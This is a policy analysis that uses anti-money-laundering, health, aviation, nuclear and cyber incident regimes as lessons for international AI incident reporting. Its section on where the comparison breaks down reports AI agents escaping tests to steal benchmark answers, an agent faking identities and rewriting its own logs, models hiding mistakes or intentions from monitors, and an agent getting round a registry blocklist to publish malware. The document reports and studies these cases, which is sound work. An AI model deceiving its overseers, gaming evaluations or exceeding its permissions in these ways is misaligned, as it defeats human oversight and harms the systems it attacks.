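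In Italy, one in 16 suspicious transaction reports from 2009 to 2021 contributed relevant information to an existing criminal case, but only one in 99 led to a new investigation, according to a study cited in *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI.

Officials do not agree on what the system is for. In *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) describes asking policymakers and prosecutors across the EU about its purpose. Their answers included reducing money laundering, fighting drug crime, confiscating assets and complying with FATF's Recommendations. A system can do well at complying with the Recommendations and badly on the other aims.

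Governments planning for AI incidents could avoid some of this confusion by choosing a measurable aim, such as reducing the number of hours between the first warning and containment.

### What does the system cost?

Financial institutions spend more than $206 billion a year complying with rules against financial crime, according to LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2023). The company sells compliance products, and its estimate is based on a survey of 1,181 professionals in the field. Pol uses a figure of more than $300 billion, about a hundred times what authorities recover.

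GAO found that 11 US banks each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million directly on anti-money-laundering compliance in 2018. These costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks, but less than 1% at each of the three largest. Eleven banks are too few to represent the whole industry, but the pattern supports the complaint that the rules burden small firms most.

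Comparing costs only with recovered money ignores the benefit of any crime prevented. By Pol's figures, compliance costs equal about a tenth of criminal income. If each dollar of criminal income causes a dollar of harm, the system would have to prevent crime worth about a tenth of that income to pay for itself. The threshold could be lower. Pietschmann and Walker cite research showing that drug abuse costs society twice what traffickers earn, and if all crime were that harmful, preventing about 5% would be enough.

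Nobody has shown that the anti-money-laundering system stops much crime. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026), a book review by a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund, describes the results as limited despite heavy investment. Much of the illicit money bypasses banks through trade schemes and informal networks, which the rules barely reach. AI oversight could similarly miss misuse if it concentrated on developers' own services, because criminals can run openly available models on their own machines.

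An AI reporting scheme would cost far less than the anti-money-laundering system does, unless governments applied frontier developers' duties to every small company that uses AI.

### How did Danske Bank's warnings go unanswered for so long?

The financial system can also fail when authorities do receive warnings. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through the accounts of foreign customers at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. Many of the customers were companies with hidden owners and links to Russia or other former Soviet states. Bruun & Hjejle, a law firm that investigated for the bank, concluded in 2018 that a large part of the payments was suspicious.

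Danske had acquired the Estonian business in 2007 by buying a Finnish bank. It later dropped a plan to move its Baltic operations onto the group's computer system because of the cost, so head office could see little of what the branch's customers were doing. Several people and institutions outside head office saw part of the problem:

| When | Who | What they knew | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
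| 2007 | Russia's central bank | Customers were moving billions of roubles a month in suspected tax evasion and money laundering | It warned the Danish regulator, which asked Danske and accepted its reassurances |
| 2007 | Estonia's regulator | An inspection found weak checks on foreign customers | It criticised the bank, but the business continued |
| 2012–2013 | Estonian and Danish regulators | Estonia was worried about the branch's foreign customers | Denmark questioned Danske and again received reassurances |
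| December 2013 | Howard Wilkinson, who ran the bank's Baltic trading business | A customer registered in Britain had filed false accounts | Wilkinson told managers in Copenhagen, who did not tell the regulators |
| 2014 | Estonia's regulator | New inspections found serious, long-running failures | It ordered changes in 2015, and Danske closed the foreign customers' accounts |

Under EU rules, Estonia supervised the controls against money laundering at Danske's Estonian branch, and Denmark supervised how Danske managed the group as a whole. The Estonian regulator could inspect the branch but had little influence over decisions in Copenhagen. The Danish regulator relied on Estonia's supervision and on Danske's own answers. Wilkinson had the most specific evidence, but he reported it to Danske, which had the strongest reason to keep it quiet.

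The Russian warning is especially relevant to AI because it came from a foreign authority, reached the right country in the first year and still did little good. The Danish regulator asked the bank about it but did not independently check the answer. A contact office for AI incidents could make the same mistake by forwarding a warning to a developer and closing the file once the developer says everything is under control.

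The European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's bank regulators, opened a formal inquiry in February 2019 into whether the Estonian and Danish regulators had broken EU law. In April, its Board of Supervisors rejected a draft finding that they had broken the law, and the inquiry ended. The board's voting members were the heads of national regulators, who were judging colleagues and might one day face an inquiry themselves. The European Court of Auditors later found written evidence of attempts to lobby members of the panel considering the case.

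In December 2022, Danske pleaded guilty in the US to conspiracy to commit bank fraud for misleading American banks about the branch's customers, and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

### What did the EU change?

The scandal strengthened the argument for a European supervisor. IIF and Deloitte's *The effectiveness of financial crime risk management reform* (2022) describes how the European Commission included one in its 2020 action plan and proposed new laws in 2021. Legislators approved the Anti-Money Laundering Authority in 2024. It began work in Frankfurt in July 2025 and took over the European Banking Authority's anti-money-laundering responsibilities at the start of 2026.

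The new authority will choose about 40 high-risk financial groups in 2027 and supervise them directly from 2028. Joint teams of its staff and national supervisors will inspect these groups, and the authority will be able to fine them. National regulators will still supervise other firms, but if a regulator fails to act, the authority can temporarily take over supervision of a firm with the Commission's approval. The authority also helps financial intelligence units analyse cross-border cases together.

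A small executive board of full-time members will make the authority's decisions about individual firms. This should avoid the conflict of interest in the Danske inquiry, where national regulators voted on each other's conduct. But the authority is still recruiting staff and writing common rules in 2026, so it is too early to judge whether it would stop another case like Danske.

Split supervision of a single AI developer already happens. The European Commission, law enforcement and several US states became involved after the Hugging Face breach, but none of them had a clear duty to compile a full account of it.

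A European AI supervisor with similar powers could solve only part of this problem, because most frontier developers have their headquarters and unreleased models outside the EU. Danske, by contrast, was an EU bank with an EU branch, subject to a common body of law. For AI, the United States and the EU would have to agree which authority leads an investigation into a developer and which others have a right to the findings.

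### Why do banks abandon whole countries?

De-risking is when banks drop whole groups of customers or countries instead of managing the risk each one poses. It can badly damage a small country whose banks have no foreign branches. Those banks usually make international payments through correspondent banks, larger banks abroad that hold accounts for them. Losing a correspondent can cut local businesses off from dollars or make international transfers slower and more expensive.

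An invented example shows why a correspondent bank might stop serving a small bank. Suppose the correspondent earns $50,000 a year from the small bank and spends $40,000 checking its payments. If the correspondent also faces a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a $500 million fine, the expected fine is $50,000 a year. It would then expect to lose $40,000 a year, even though the small bank has probably done nothing wrong.

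Rice, von Peter and Boar, economists who studied correspondent banking for the Bank for International Settlements, found that the number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments rose. Anti-money-laundering rules contributed to the fall, but so did low profits and mergers. Nazzari and Reuter describe serious effects in poor countries. According to *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), a summary of their research on the Global Anticorruption Blog, South Sudan, which has been unable to comply with FATF's Recommendations, has had trouble obtaining international finance and has lost development assistance.

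The system also harms migrants and charities. In 2013, Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which many Somali families used to receive money from relatives abroad. A 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds of US charities working internationally had problems with banks, such as delayed transfers.

De-risking can also make crime harder to detect. People who lose access to banks may carry cash or use informal networks, which produce fewer records for investigators.

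The AI counterpart would be a developer withdrawing its services from an entire country because of incidents there. Developers already restrict access by country for legal and security reasons. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies elsewhere with majority Chinese ownership. Those decisions did not come from incident-reporting rules, but they show that excluding whole countries is technically and commercially possible.

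Developers are fairly likely to withdraw from more countries if governments impose large fines for misuse, especially from small, poor countries that bring them little revenue. Losing access to a developer would do less damage than losing access to dollars, because people could switch to another developer or an openly available model. But some of them would then use systems that no company monitors. A law could make developers less likely to withdraw by penalising them for ignoring particular warnings, rather than for the number of incidents in a country.

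### When governments use the rules against critics

Rules against hidden money can also give governments a respectable reason to investigate opponents. Levi notes that "terrorism" is a disputed term partly because governments can use it to suppress minority struggles, and calls for more research into whether greater financial transparency helps governments suppress political opposition.

In 2020, Serbia's financial intelligence unit asked banks for information about dozens of charities, activists and journalists, including investigative reporters. That December, Ugandan authorities froze the accounts of several civil society organisations a few weeks before a general election, citing concerns about terrorist financing. Nicaragua closed large numbers of non-profit organisations using rules it presented as compliance with international standards, and FATF publicly expressed concern that the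 country was misapplying FATF standards.

The standards required each government to build a national office with access to financial records, and they encouraged foreign governments and banks to treat that office's requests as legitimate. These cases do not show that the standards caused the repression, since a government determined to silence its critics could use another law.

An AI incident network could be abused in the same way. A government might report that a journalist had used AI to produce "extremist" material and ask the developer for the journalist's identity and conversations. Some governments are very likely to try this if the network handles misuse by named users. The danger is much lower for reports of accidents, because a report about a model that escaped from a test doesn't need to name any user.

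The Egmont Group's limits on how recipients use information would help, but they depend on the recipient keeping its promise. A developer or incident office should therefore be able to refuse requests about political speech, even if the requesting government calls the case a security incident.

### FATF's attempts to repair the damage

FATF began studying the unintended consequences of its standards in 2021, more than 30 years after it was founded. In November 2023, it revised Recommendation 8, which covers non-profit organisations. Under the revised standard, governments should not treat the whole sector as suspicious. They should apply focused, proportionate measures to the organisations most at risk of misuse by terrorists, without unduly disrupting legitimate charity work.

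In February 2025, FATF changed Recommendation 1, on how countries should respond to different levels of risk. It replaced the word "commensurate" with "proportionate" and made clear that countries should allow and encourage simpler checks where risks are lower. Guidance published in June 2025 explains how this could help people without standard documents open accounts. For instance, a bank might accept other proof of identity for an account that permits only small payments.

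These changes give banks and charities better arguments against excessive checks, and assessors can criticise a country that ignores the changes. They do much less to alter the incentives in the correspondent-bank example, because a bank still loses little by refusing a small customer and might lose a great deal by accepting the wrong one.

Rules for AI incident response should include safeguards from the start against developers withdrawing from countries and against political misuse. Officials will find it harder to reverse these practices once developers have designed their systems to exclude a country or police are used to receiving conversation records.

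### Do AI conversations need more protection than bank records?

Judge and Kashyap (2024) describe the history of the US anti-money-laundering system as "a largely one-way ratchet", with its aims and scope growing over time. They add that the system can intrude on civil liberties in ways that are not apparent. A customer may never learn that a bank has filed a report about them, and so never have a chance to correct it.

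AI monitoring could be more intrusive than bank monitoring, because a chatbot conversation could reveal someone's symptoms, fears and family problems, while a bank record might show only that they paid a clinic. US law has traditionally given people little constitutional protection for information they hand to a company, but *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, explains why courts might treat AI conversations differently.

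The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records and report certain transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*. The Act covered specific kinds of transactions, had a clear connection to law enforcement, and did not let the government look directly at banks' records without legal process. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court went further and held that customers generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a bank. Applied to AI, that rule would leave conversations on a developer's servers with little protection under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches.

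Later decisions have narrowed the rule for digital information. In 2010, a federal appeals court gave emails stored by another company more protection than ordinary business records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected records of a mobile phone's location, even though a telephone company held them. De Mello Barreto applies three factors from that decision to AI:

- **How revealing the information is.** Location records can suggest whom someone knows, while AI conversations can expose thoughts and relationships directly.
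- **How much it covers.** The court was concerned about a technology with 400 million devices. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users.
- **Whether collection is automatic and hard to avoid.** This is the weakest argument for protecting AI conversations, because people still choose what to type. It will become stronger as companies build AI into ordinary software that people need for work.

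Courts have not settled the question, so De Mello Barreto is predicting how they might rule. The argument is persuasive on the first two factors. It concludes that blanket monitoring could be unlawful and that AI rules may need stronger safeguards than the Bank Secrecy Act, but not that the Constitution would forbid all record-keeping.

### Reporting without searching everyone

US law on child sexual abuse material offers one possible compromise. Online companies must report any such material they find, but they do not have to search for it. Appeals courts have upheld this arrangement because the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, not voluntary searches by companies. One court explained that requiring a company to report material is different from requiring it to search.

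An AI law could similarly require developers to report dangerous misuse they discover, without requiring them to read every conversation. As with other reporting duties, developers could avoid having to report by looking less carefully. De Mello Barreto points out that they could also let users run models on their own devices, where the company cannot see what users do. A duty to monitor would prevent some of this avoidance but make a constitutional challenge more likely.

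If governments require monitoring, de Mello Barreto suggests several limits. Automated systems could look only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. The law could forbid companies from sending unflagged conversations to the government in bulk, set dates for deleting the data, and prevent police from using it to pursue other crimes. Independent boards could check whether the monitoring was expanding, and users could sue over improper access.

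The ban on other uses would be the most important protection for dissidents, but an officer who found evidence of an ordinary fraud while looking for a bioweapon might have to ignore it. That is a reasonable condition for access to something as private as AI conversations. Without the ban, a system created for rare catastrophes could gradually become a way to search everyone's conversations for any offence.

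The US Constitution would also give little protection to most foreigners living abroad, even though their conversations may be stored on American servers. Countries joining an incident network would need to agree on privacy rules for each other's residents, including how long an office may keep a report and whether someone can challenge a false accusation.

Governments can make faster progress on incidents that involve no users. For example, officials could have received the activity logs of OpenAI's test agents, with passwords and personal data stolen from victims removed, without reading any customer's conversations.

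## Where does the comparison break down?

Activity logs from a developer's own test agents have no real counterpart among suspicious activity reports, because banks report on their customers, while a developer whose agents escape from a test has to report on itself. Seven further differences limit what AI incident response can borrow from finance. Some matter less than they first appear, and others matter only for certain kinds of incident.

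### Reporting on yourself

A developer that reports on itself decides which activity to monitor, what counts as an incident and when to announce it. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the 2026 incidents, gives examples of what such reporting can leave out. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of the cases it disclosed. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of its four break-ins. The research group Transluce, using public records that no developer controlled, found that similar agent activity had occurred in March, two months before the earliest activity previously known.

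A company's explanation of an incident can also change. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing this.

Banks also report on themselves when their own controls fail, and Danske showed that this self-reporting can fail badly. Outside inspection is the remedy in both fields. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reduced penalties for companies that find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and fix it, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. Unlike protection for reports alone, this rewards companies for looking for violations.

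Inspectors should also ask how much activity a company checked. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that ten of its 122 test runs contained unsanctioned actions. Without the total number of runs, nobody could tell whether these actions were rare or common.

### A few developers instead of thousands of banks

There are so few frontier developers that officials can read every report, but if one company doesn't report, they lose a large share of the information. Anonymity is also much harder to provide. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that a rare combination of details can identify the source of a report even after someone removes the names. A report about agents escaping from a cybersecurity test in July could have come from only a handful of companies.

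An AI incident office should therefore limit who can read a report rather than rely on removing names. It can make up for having few reporting companies by visiting each one and inspecting its records, which no financial intelligence unit could do with every bank.

### Accidents, and models that conceal them

Launderers hide on purpose, whereas many AI incidents are accidents with no offender to tip off. But AI systems can also produce misleading records. In one of the UK institute's tests, an agent invented several identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. When the maintainer challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. During training, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote summaries to continue long tasks and included instructions to conceal mistakes, which a monitor caught six weeks later.

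So accident investigators still need some of a bank's scepticism about records. Neither they nor banks need to prove intent. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) points out that banks often have no stable definition of suspicious behaviour in advance and look for patterns that may change.

Penalties can also increase concealment, much as bank customers learned to split their deposits to stay under reporting limits. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which researchers penalised a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model continued to misbehave but hid its intentions. A regulator that fined companies for every worrying sentence in their logs could encourage them to train models this way, and so lose one of its best sources of warning.

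### What if nobody agrees on the cause?

A bank's ledger shows that money moved from one account to another, even if the reason is disputed, but AI's part in a harm can be much less clear. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that investigators often cannot tell whether a harm would have happened without the AI. If someone's mental health worsens over months of conversations with a chatbot, there may be no single exchange that caused it.

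Even when everyone knows whose model acted, they may not know why it did so. Hugging Face thinks OpenAI's agents broke in to steal the test answers. METR found that agents most often joined because they were curious about the scoring system and hoped to trick it. According to OpenAI, most agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check their method. The fix depends on the explanation. A company would protect the answers if Hugging Face is right, but change the scoring or its instructions if OpenAI is right.

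Early reports do not have to settle these questions. A developer can report what its model did and state separately how confident it is about the cause. For compensation, *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes that developers who keep their models and methods closed should have to prove that their model did not cause a reported harm. That seems fair for a break-in, where the developer may have the only useful logs. It would be much harsher for harms such as depression or political polarisation, which have many causes that a developer cannot rule out.

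### Models that need no intermediary

Most electronic payments pass through a bank or another company that can check them, but an AI request may not. Anyone can run an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights) on a private computer, where the developer has no account to suspend or logs to search.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari examines twenty ways to oversee AI in use, such as identifying customers and limiting how many requests they can make. Ten could be main tools for cloud platforms, seven for national regulators and one for voluntary industry schemes. The ten for cloud platforms become ineffective when a model runs on the user's own hardware. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its built-in safeguards.

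Cash also moves outside banks, but a launderer who wants to buy a block of flats usually has to deal with a bank eventually. Similarly, an AI agent that attacks someone has to use other people's systems. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, a public library of software packages. It found a disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked, then published a malicious package that 15 systems installed. A longer blocklist at PyPI might have stopped the attack at registration, whichever model was behind it.

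Email providers, website hosts and the operators of software libraries should be part of an AI incident network even though they do not develop models, because they can catch agents that act on the internet. However, they cannot see someone asking a private model how to make a pathogen, and neither reports from developers nor faster information sharing between governments would solve that problem.

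### No equivalent of access to dollars

FATF's lists get much of their force from countries' need for foreign banks. The nearest equivalent for AI is access to advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that governments can detect large computing facilities, restrict sales of the chips used in them, and measure computing power. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022.

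Export controls do not show where a chip goes after its sale or who later rents time on it. Chips that measure their own use could help, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips. A country under a chip ban would also keep the models it has already trained. China would be unlikely to accept a penalty for poor incident reporting as neutral if it resembled the controls the United States already uses to slow China's AI industry.

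A network for sharing warnings may need less pressure on its members than a network for standards. Financial intelligence units mostly answer each other's requests because they will need answers to their own. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson and Koh), written before the two governments announced their channel, similarly proposes voluntary notices that work because both sides see a benefit. A government might plausibly give notice when thieves have stolen a model that threatens both countries, but it is less likely to do so when it could hide an embarrassing failure at a leading national company.

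### Capabilities that states want to keep secret

A report about an unreleased AI model might reveal a national advantage, which a money-laundering report rarely does. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have commercial reasons to withhold information about capabilities and security reasons not to disclose vulnerabilities. They also think China cannot accept outside access to its companies' model weights.

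Bad relations can make even an existing channel useless. Karson and Koh note that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. The two countries' separate military phone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call.

Karson and Koh would put the AI channel in civilian agencies, use it regularly outside emergencies, and limit it to technical facts. A government could, for example, send the internet addresses an agent was using and instructions for blocking it, without explaining how the developer trained the model. Some risk would remain, since the difficulty of an attack could reveal a model's hacking ability. But another government would probably learn that anyway if the agents attacked its hospitals.

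### Harm that nobody can undo

A bank can sometimes return stolen money days after the theft, but nobody can recall model weights that thieves have copied around the world. A cyberattack on a hospital could also endanger patients within minutes. Gomez and colleagues therefore assess irreversibility separately from the size of the harm. They ask whether responders can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and repair the damage to society. A later stage can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

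Fast incidents can start slowly. The first known message on OpenAI's improvised message board appeared on 12 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires its responders to pause any suspicious activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes telling a government agency within 24 hours and letting it coordinate emergency containment. A day is too long to wait for the first decision to stop an agent, so the developer must be able to stop it immediately and notify the government afterwards.

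### Which incidents most resemble financial crime?

The financial chain fits deliberate misuse by a customer much better than the other main types of AI incident.

| Type of incident | Fit with finance | What carries over | What AI needs instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A customer uses a model for crime | Good | Reports of suspicion, secrecy towards the suspect, intelligence exchange | Oversight that reaches open-weight models |
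| A model acts beyond its developer's control | Partial | National contact offices and urgent requests | Immediate containment, warnings to victims and independent investigation |
| Someone steals model weights | Partial | Secure alerts and limits on using the information | Notice before confirmed harm, because recovery may be impossible |
| Harm builds slowly across a population | Poor | Combining small signals from different places | Health data and regular measurement |

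Governments can use parts of the existing anti-money-laundering system to deal with criminal misuse of AI. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report suspicions that involve generative AI or deepfakes, and the authority can retrieve those reports separately. The reports could help police find an AI-assisted fraud, but not an escaped model.

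Developers should sometimes report an incident before it causes any harm, as when someone steals a model's weights. The developer can detect the theft but may never learn what the thief does with the model. Gomez and colleagues would require an immediate alert when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. Cloud companies that received such an alert could search their servers for the stolen model, although it might be running elsewhere.

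The comparison is weakest for slow harm because there may be no single event to report. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users, or 0.07%, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused these risk factors. Requiring an international alert for every such case would produce a constant stream of alerts, but ignoring all the cases could hide a real problem.

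Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from a different part of financial regulation, in which firms track fraud losses and raise an alarm when the losses exceed an agreed tolerance. Suppose 7 in 10,000 users normally show a warning sign and the tolerance is 8. If the rate rises to 10 after a model update, the developer would have to report the change, even though no single conversation would justify a report. Companies would first have to agree what to count. Drug regulators also look for rare side effects in large numbers of reports, and Ansari considers their method a better model than finance for monitoring AI systems after release.

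### Health rules for early notice

The International Health Regulations are a more useful precedent than FATF for rapid notice between governments. They bind almost every country and set short deadlines. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that a government has 48 hours to assess an event and 24 hours after that to notify the World Health Organization if the event may be an international emergency. Governments must report even a single case of some diseases, including smallpox and SARS. An AI version could require the same for any theft of a frontier model or loss of control over one.

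Two other rules would be useful for countries without a frontier developer. A government must report evidence of a health risk outside its own territory, and it must reply within 24 hours when WHO asks it to verify an event. If agents attacked a hospital in Kenya, equivalent rules for AI would let Kenya start the process by reporting the attack and would require the United States or China to reply.

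Legal deadlines have not guaranteed early warnings. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* describes delays during the West African Ebola outbreak and at the start of COVID-19, when late local reporting set back the global response by several weeks. The study's protocol, *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, explains that timely reporting depends on both the capacity to detect an outbreak and the willingness to report it. A 24-hour reporting deadline does not help when officials have not noticed an outbreak. WHO (2026) has set a 2030 target for every country to detect new threats within 24 hours.

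Countries can also reject stronger rules. The United States formally rejected the amendments that took effect in September 2025, and South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, notes that a few others did too, mainly on grounds of sovereignty. An AI treaty with the same deadlines would face similar objections, as well as the problem of commercial secrets.

A smaller agreement might be easier. An article in Just Security proposes that national AI safety institutes, including China's, commit to exchanging incident data within 24 to 48 hours when harm crosses a border. The institutes would still need a legal right to obtain that data from companies.

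### Aviation for investigation, and its limits

Aviation handles accidents better than finance does because its investigators look for causes instead of someone to punish. EU aviation law requires some reports, allows voluntary ones, and protects people who make honest mistakes. An investigator of AI incidents working this way could compare the three explanations for the Hugging Face breach without having to decide who is liable.

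Finding a cause does not ensure that anyone acts on it in time. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, investigators published a preliminary report within a month. The US regulator warned pilots about the aircraft's automatic controls but let airlines keep flying it. A second crash in Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 157 people. An independent AI investigator would therefore need a quick way to recommend a suspension, and a regulator willing to order it.

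### Nuclear notification after Chernobyl

Chernobyl shows the risk of waiting until after a disaster to agree on notification rules. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but other countries learned that something was wrong only when a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation two days later. Within five months, governments adopted a convention on early notification, which requires a country to notify others of an accident if radiation could cross a border and threaten their safety. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that Cold War tensions had previously blocked binding agreements on nuclear safety, so the convention suggests that rivals can accept a narrow duty once they share an obvious danger.

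The convention did not solve the problem of an unwilling government. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was responsible. The amount was too small to endanger people elsewhere, so the convention may not have required notice. California's harm threshold left a similar gap in the Hugging Face case.

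Radiation also leaves physical evidence that other countries can measure. A model escape may leave only logs on private servers, so an AI convention would depend much more on companies' willingness to report and on outsiders' ability to inspect them.

### Computer emergency teams for containment

Computer emergency response teams help organisations understand an attack, repair the flaw it exploited and warn others. Unlike police, they can do this without first identifying the attacker. *FLARE-AI* (2026) reports that government and technical teams have begun to include AI vulnerabilities in this work. These teams would be natural recipients of warnings about software flaws that escaped AI agents exploit.

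Their main weakness is that organisations can ignore or miss their advice. The WannaCry ransomware attack in May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, had not installed it. Wilkinson and colleagues report that some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. An independent researcher stopped the spread by registering an internet domain.

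Technical experts could cooperate informally across borders, but no international institution had authority over the response. In an AI incident, an agent could also find another flaw after the first was repaired, so response teams would need direct contact with the developer or cloud company that could shut the agent down.

The table gives rough judgements of how well each system performs the functions an AI incident network would need.

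| Function | Finance | Health regulations | Aviation | Nuclear convention | Computer emergency teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report deliberate misuse | Strong, but many reports go unread | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| Warn other governments early | Weak; 30 business days for an interim reply | Strong rules, but governments have reported late | Partial | Strong rules, but a high threshold | Partial; often informal |
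| Learn from accidents | Weak | Partial | Strong, but others must act on the findings | Weak | Partial |
| Contain harm quickly | Partial; some urgent payment holds | Partial; depends on national authorities | Partial; regulators can ground aircraft | Weak | Strong advice, but owners must act |
| Put pressure on governments | Strong for laws, weaker for results | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak |

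## What would an AI incident network built from the parts that carry over do?

An AI incident network could combine contact offices like those in finance with the early deadlines used in health and the technical skills of computer emergency teams. Its members would still need a rule for which incidents to report to each other. A rule that is too narrow may leave a foreign hospital unaware of an attack until its own computers fail, and one that is too broad will bring the offices more reports than they can read.

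### Which incidents should go abroad?

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed answer in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They considered 27 possible criteria drawn from AI laws, incident databases and other fields, and kept eight. Someone handling an incident works through the eight in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means the incident calls for an international response, "alert" means other countries are sent information or support, and "discard" means no international action is needed.

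| | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Did AI help cause the incident? | Discard if clearly not; keep the case open if the answer is uncertain |
| 2 | Do the rules cover this field of use? | Continue, because the criteria exclude no field |
| 3 | Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken a dangerous model's weights, with no confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to stop its system? | Escalate immediately if any answer is yes |
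| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | If so, judge their harm together |
| 5 | Has harm in any one category become "severe" or "catastrophic"? | Escalate if yes |
| 6 | Do countries need to work together to contain the harm or respond to its spread? | Escalate if yes; alert if harm is crossing borders but is reversible and needs no foreign help to contain |
| 7 | Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others? | Escalate if yes |
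| 8 | Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other developers or countries may share? | Alert if the harm would have been severe; otherwise discard |

Under the fourth criterion, incidents count as related if they share a technical component and occur within about 30 days of each other. The limit is 60 days for similar uses or groups of users, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models, because evidence from separate companies takes longer to emerge. A single developer can reliably spot only the technical links, so an office that receives reports from several developers has to look for the rest.

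For the seventh criterion, Gomez and colleagues measure permanence with a number, *D*, from 0 (responders can restore everything) to 1 (they can restore nothing). If an attack locks a hospital out of 100,000 patient records and staff can eventually restore 70,000, *D* for the technical damage is 0.3. On the first day, however, nobody knows which backups survived, so the office should assume the worst plausible value, perhaps 1, and lower it later. The economists Arrow and Fisher argued similarly in 1974 that when environmental damage may be permanent, it is worth keeping options open until better information arrives.

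None of the eight criteria depends on intent, because responders can rarely establish it in the first hours. In finance, by contrast, a bank usually files a report because it suspects a crime.

### How did the criteria perform?

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real incidents and several variations of each. They escalated five:

- state-sponsored hackers using Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries
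- users of xAI's Grok making sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour
- psychological harm associated with chatbots
- a Russian military intelligence campaign that used AI to produce fake news
- a network of websites that planted pro-Kremlin articles for AI models to learn from

Two incidents led to alerts. In one, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and found about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

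Gomez and colleagues discarded the other three. One was an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Another was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets. The last was a school shooting in Canada by someone whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had closed for violent activity without telling the police. The criteria cover harm that AI helps to cause, so a developer's failure to pass on a warning did not qualify.

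The paper is inconsistent about why it includes some incidents and excludes others. In one passage the Grok images qualify because they meet the severity criterion, but in another they never reach "severe" and qualify because they spread across borders. The paper rejects the military case under a military exclusion, although criterion 2 excludes no field. It also discards the ricin plot, which is strange because criterion 1 keeps a case open while AI's role is unclear. Two national offices using the same text could easily reach different answers about the same attack.

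The test is also weak evidence that the criteria select the right incidents. The same people wrote the criteria, picked the cases and judged the results, with no independent set of correct answers. They also used information that responders would not have had in the first hours. Two of the five escalated incidents share an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and they recommend exercises with a wider group.

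All ten incidents were also serious or controversial enough to attract attention, so the test could not show how many trivial cases would be escalated. Suppose a scammer uses a chatbot to take €300 from one person in Spain and €300 from another in Portugal. The harm is minor, but criterion 6 requires escalating any incident with confirmed harm in two countries. A network that followed this rule would soon be handling thousands of petty frauds. It would be better to escalate an incident only if the harm is at least "substantial", the middle level of the five-level severity scale, or if one country needs another to act.

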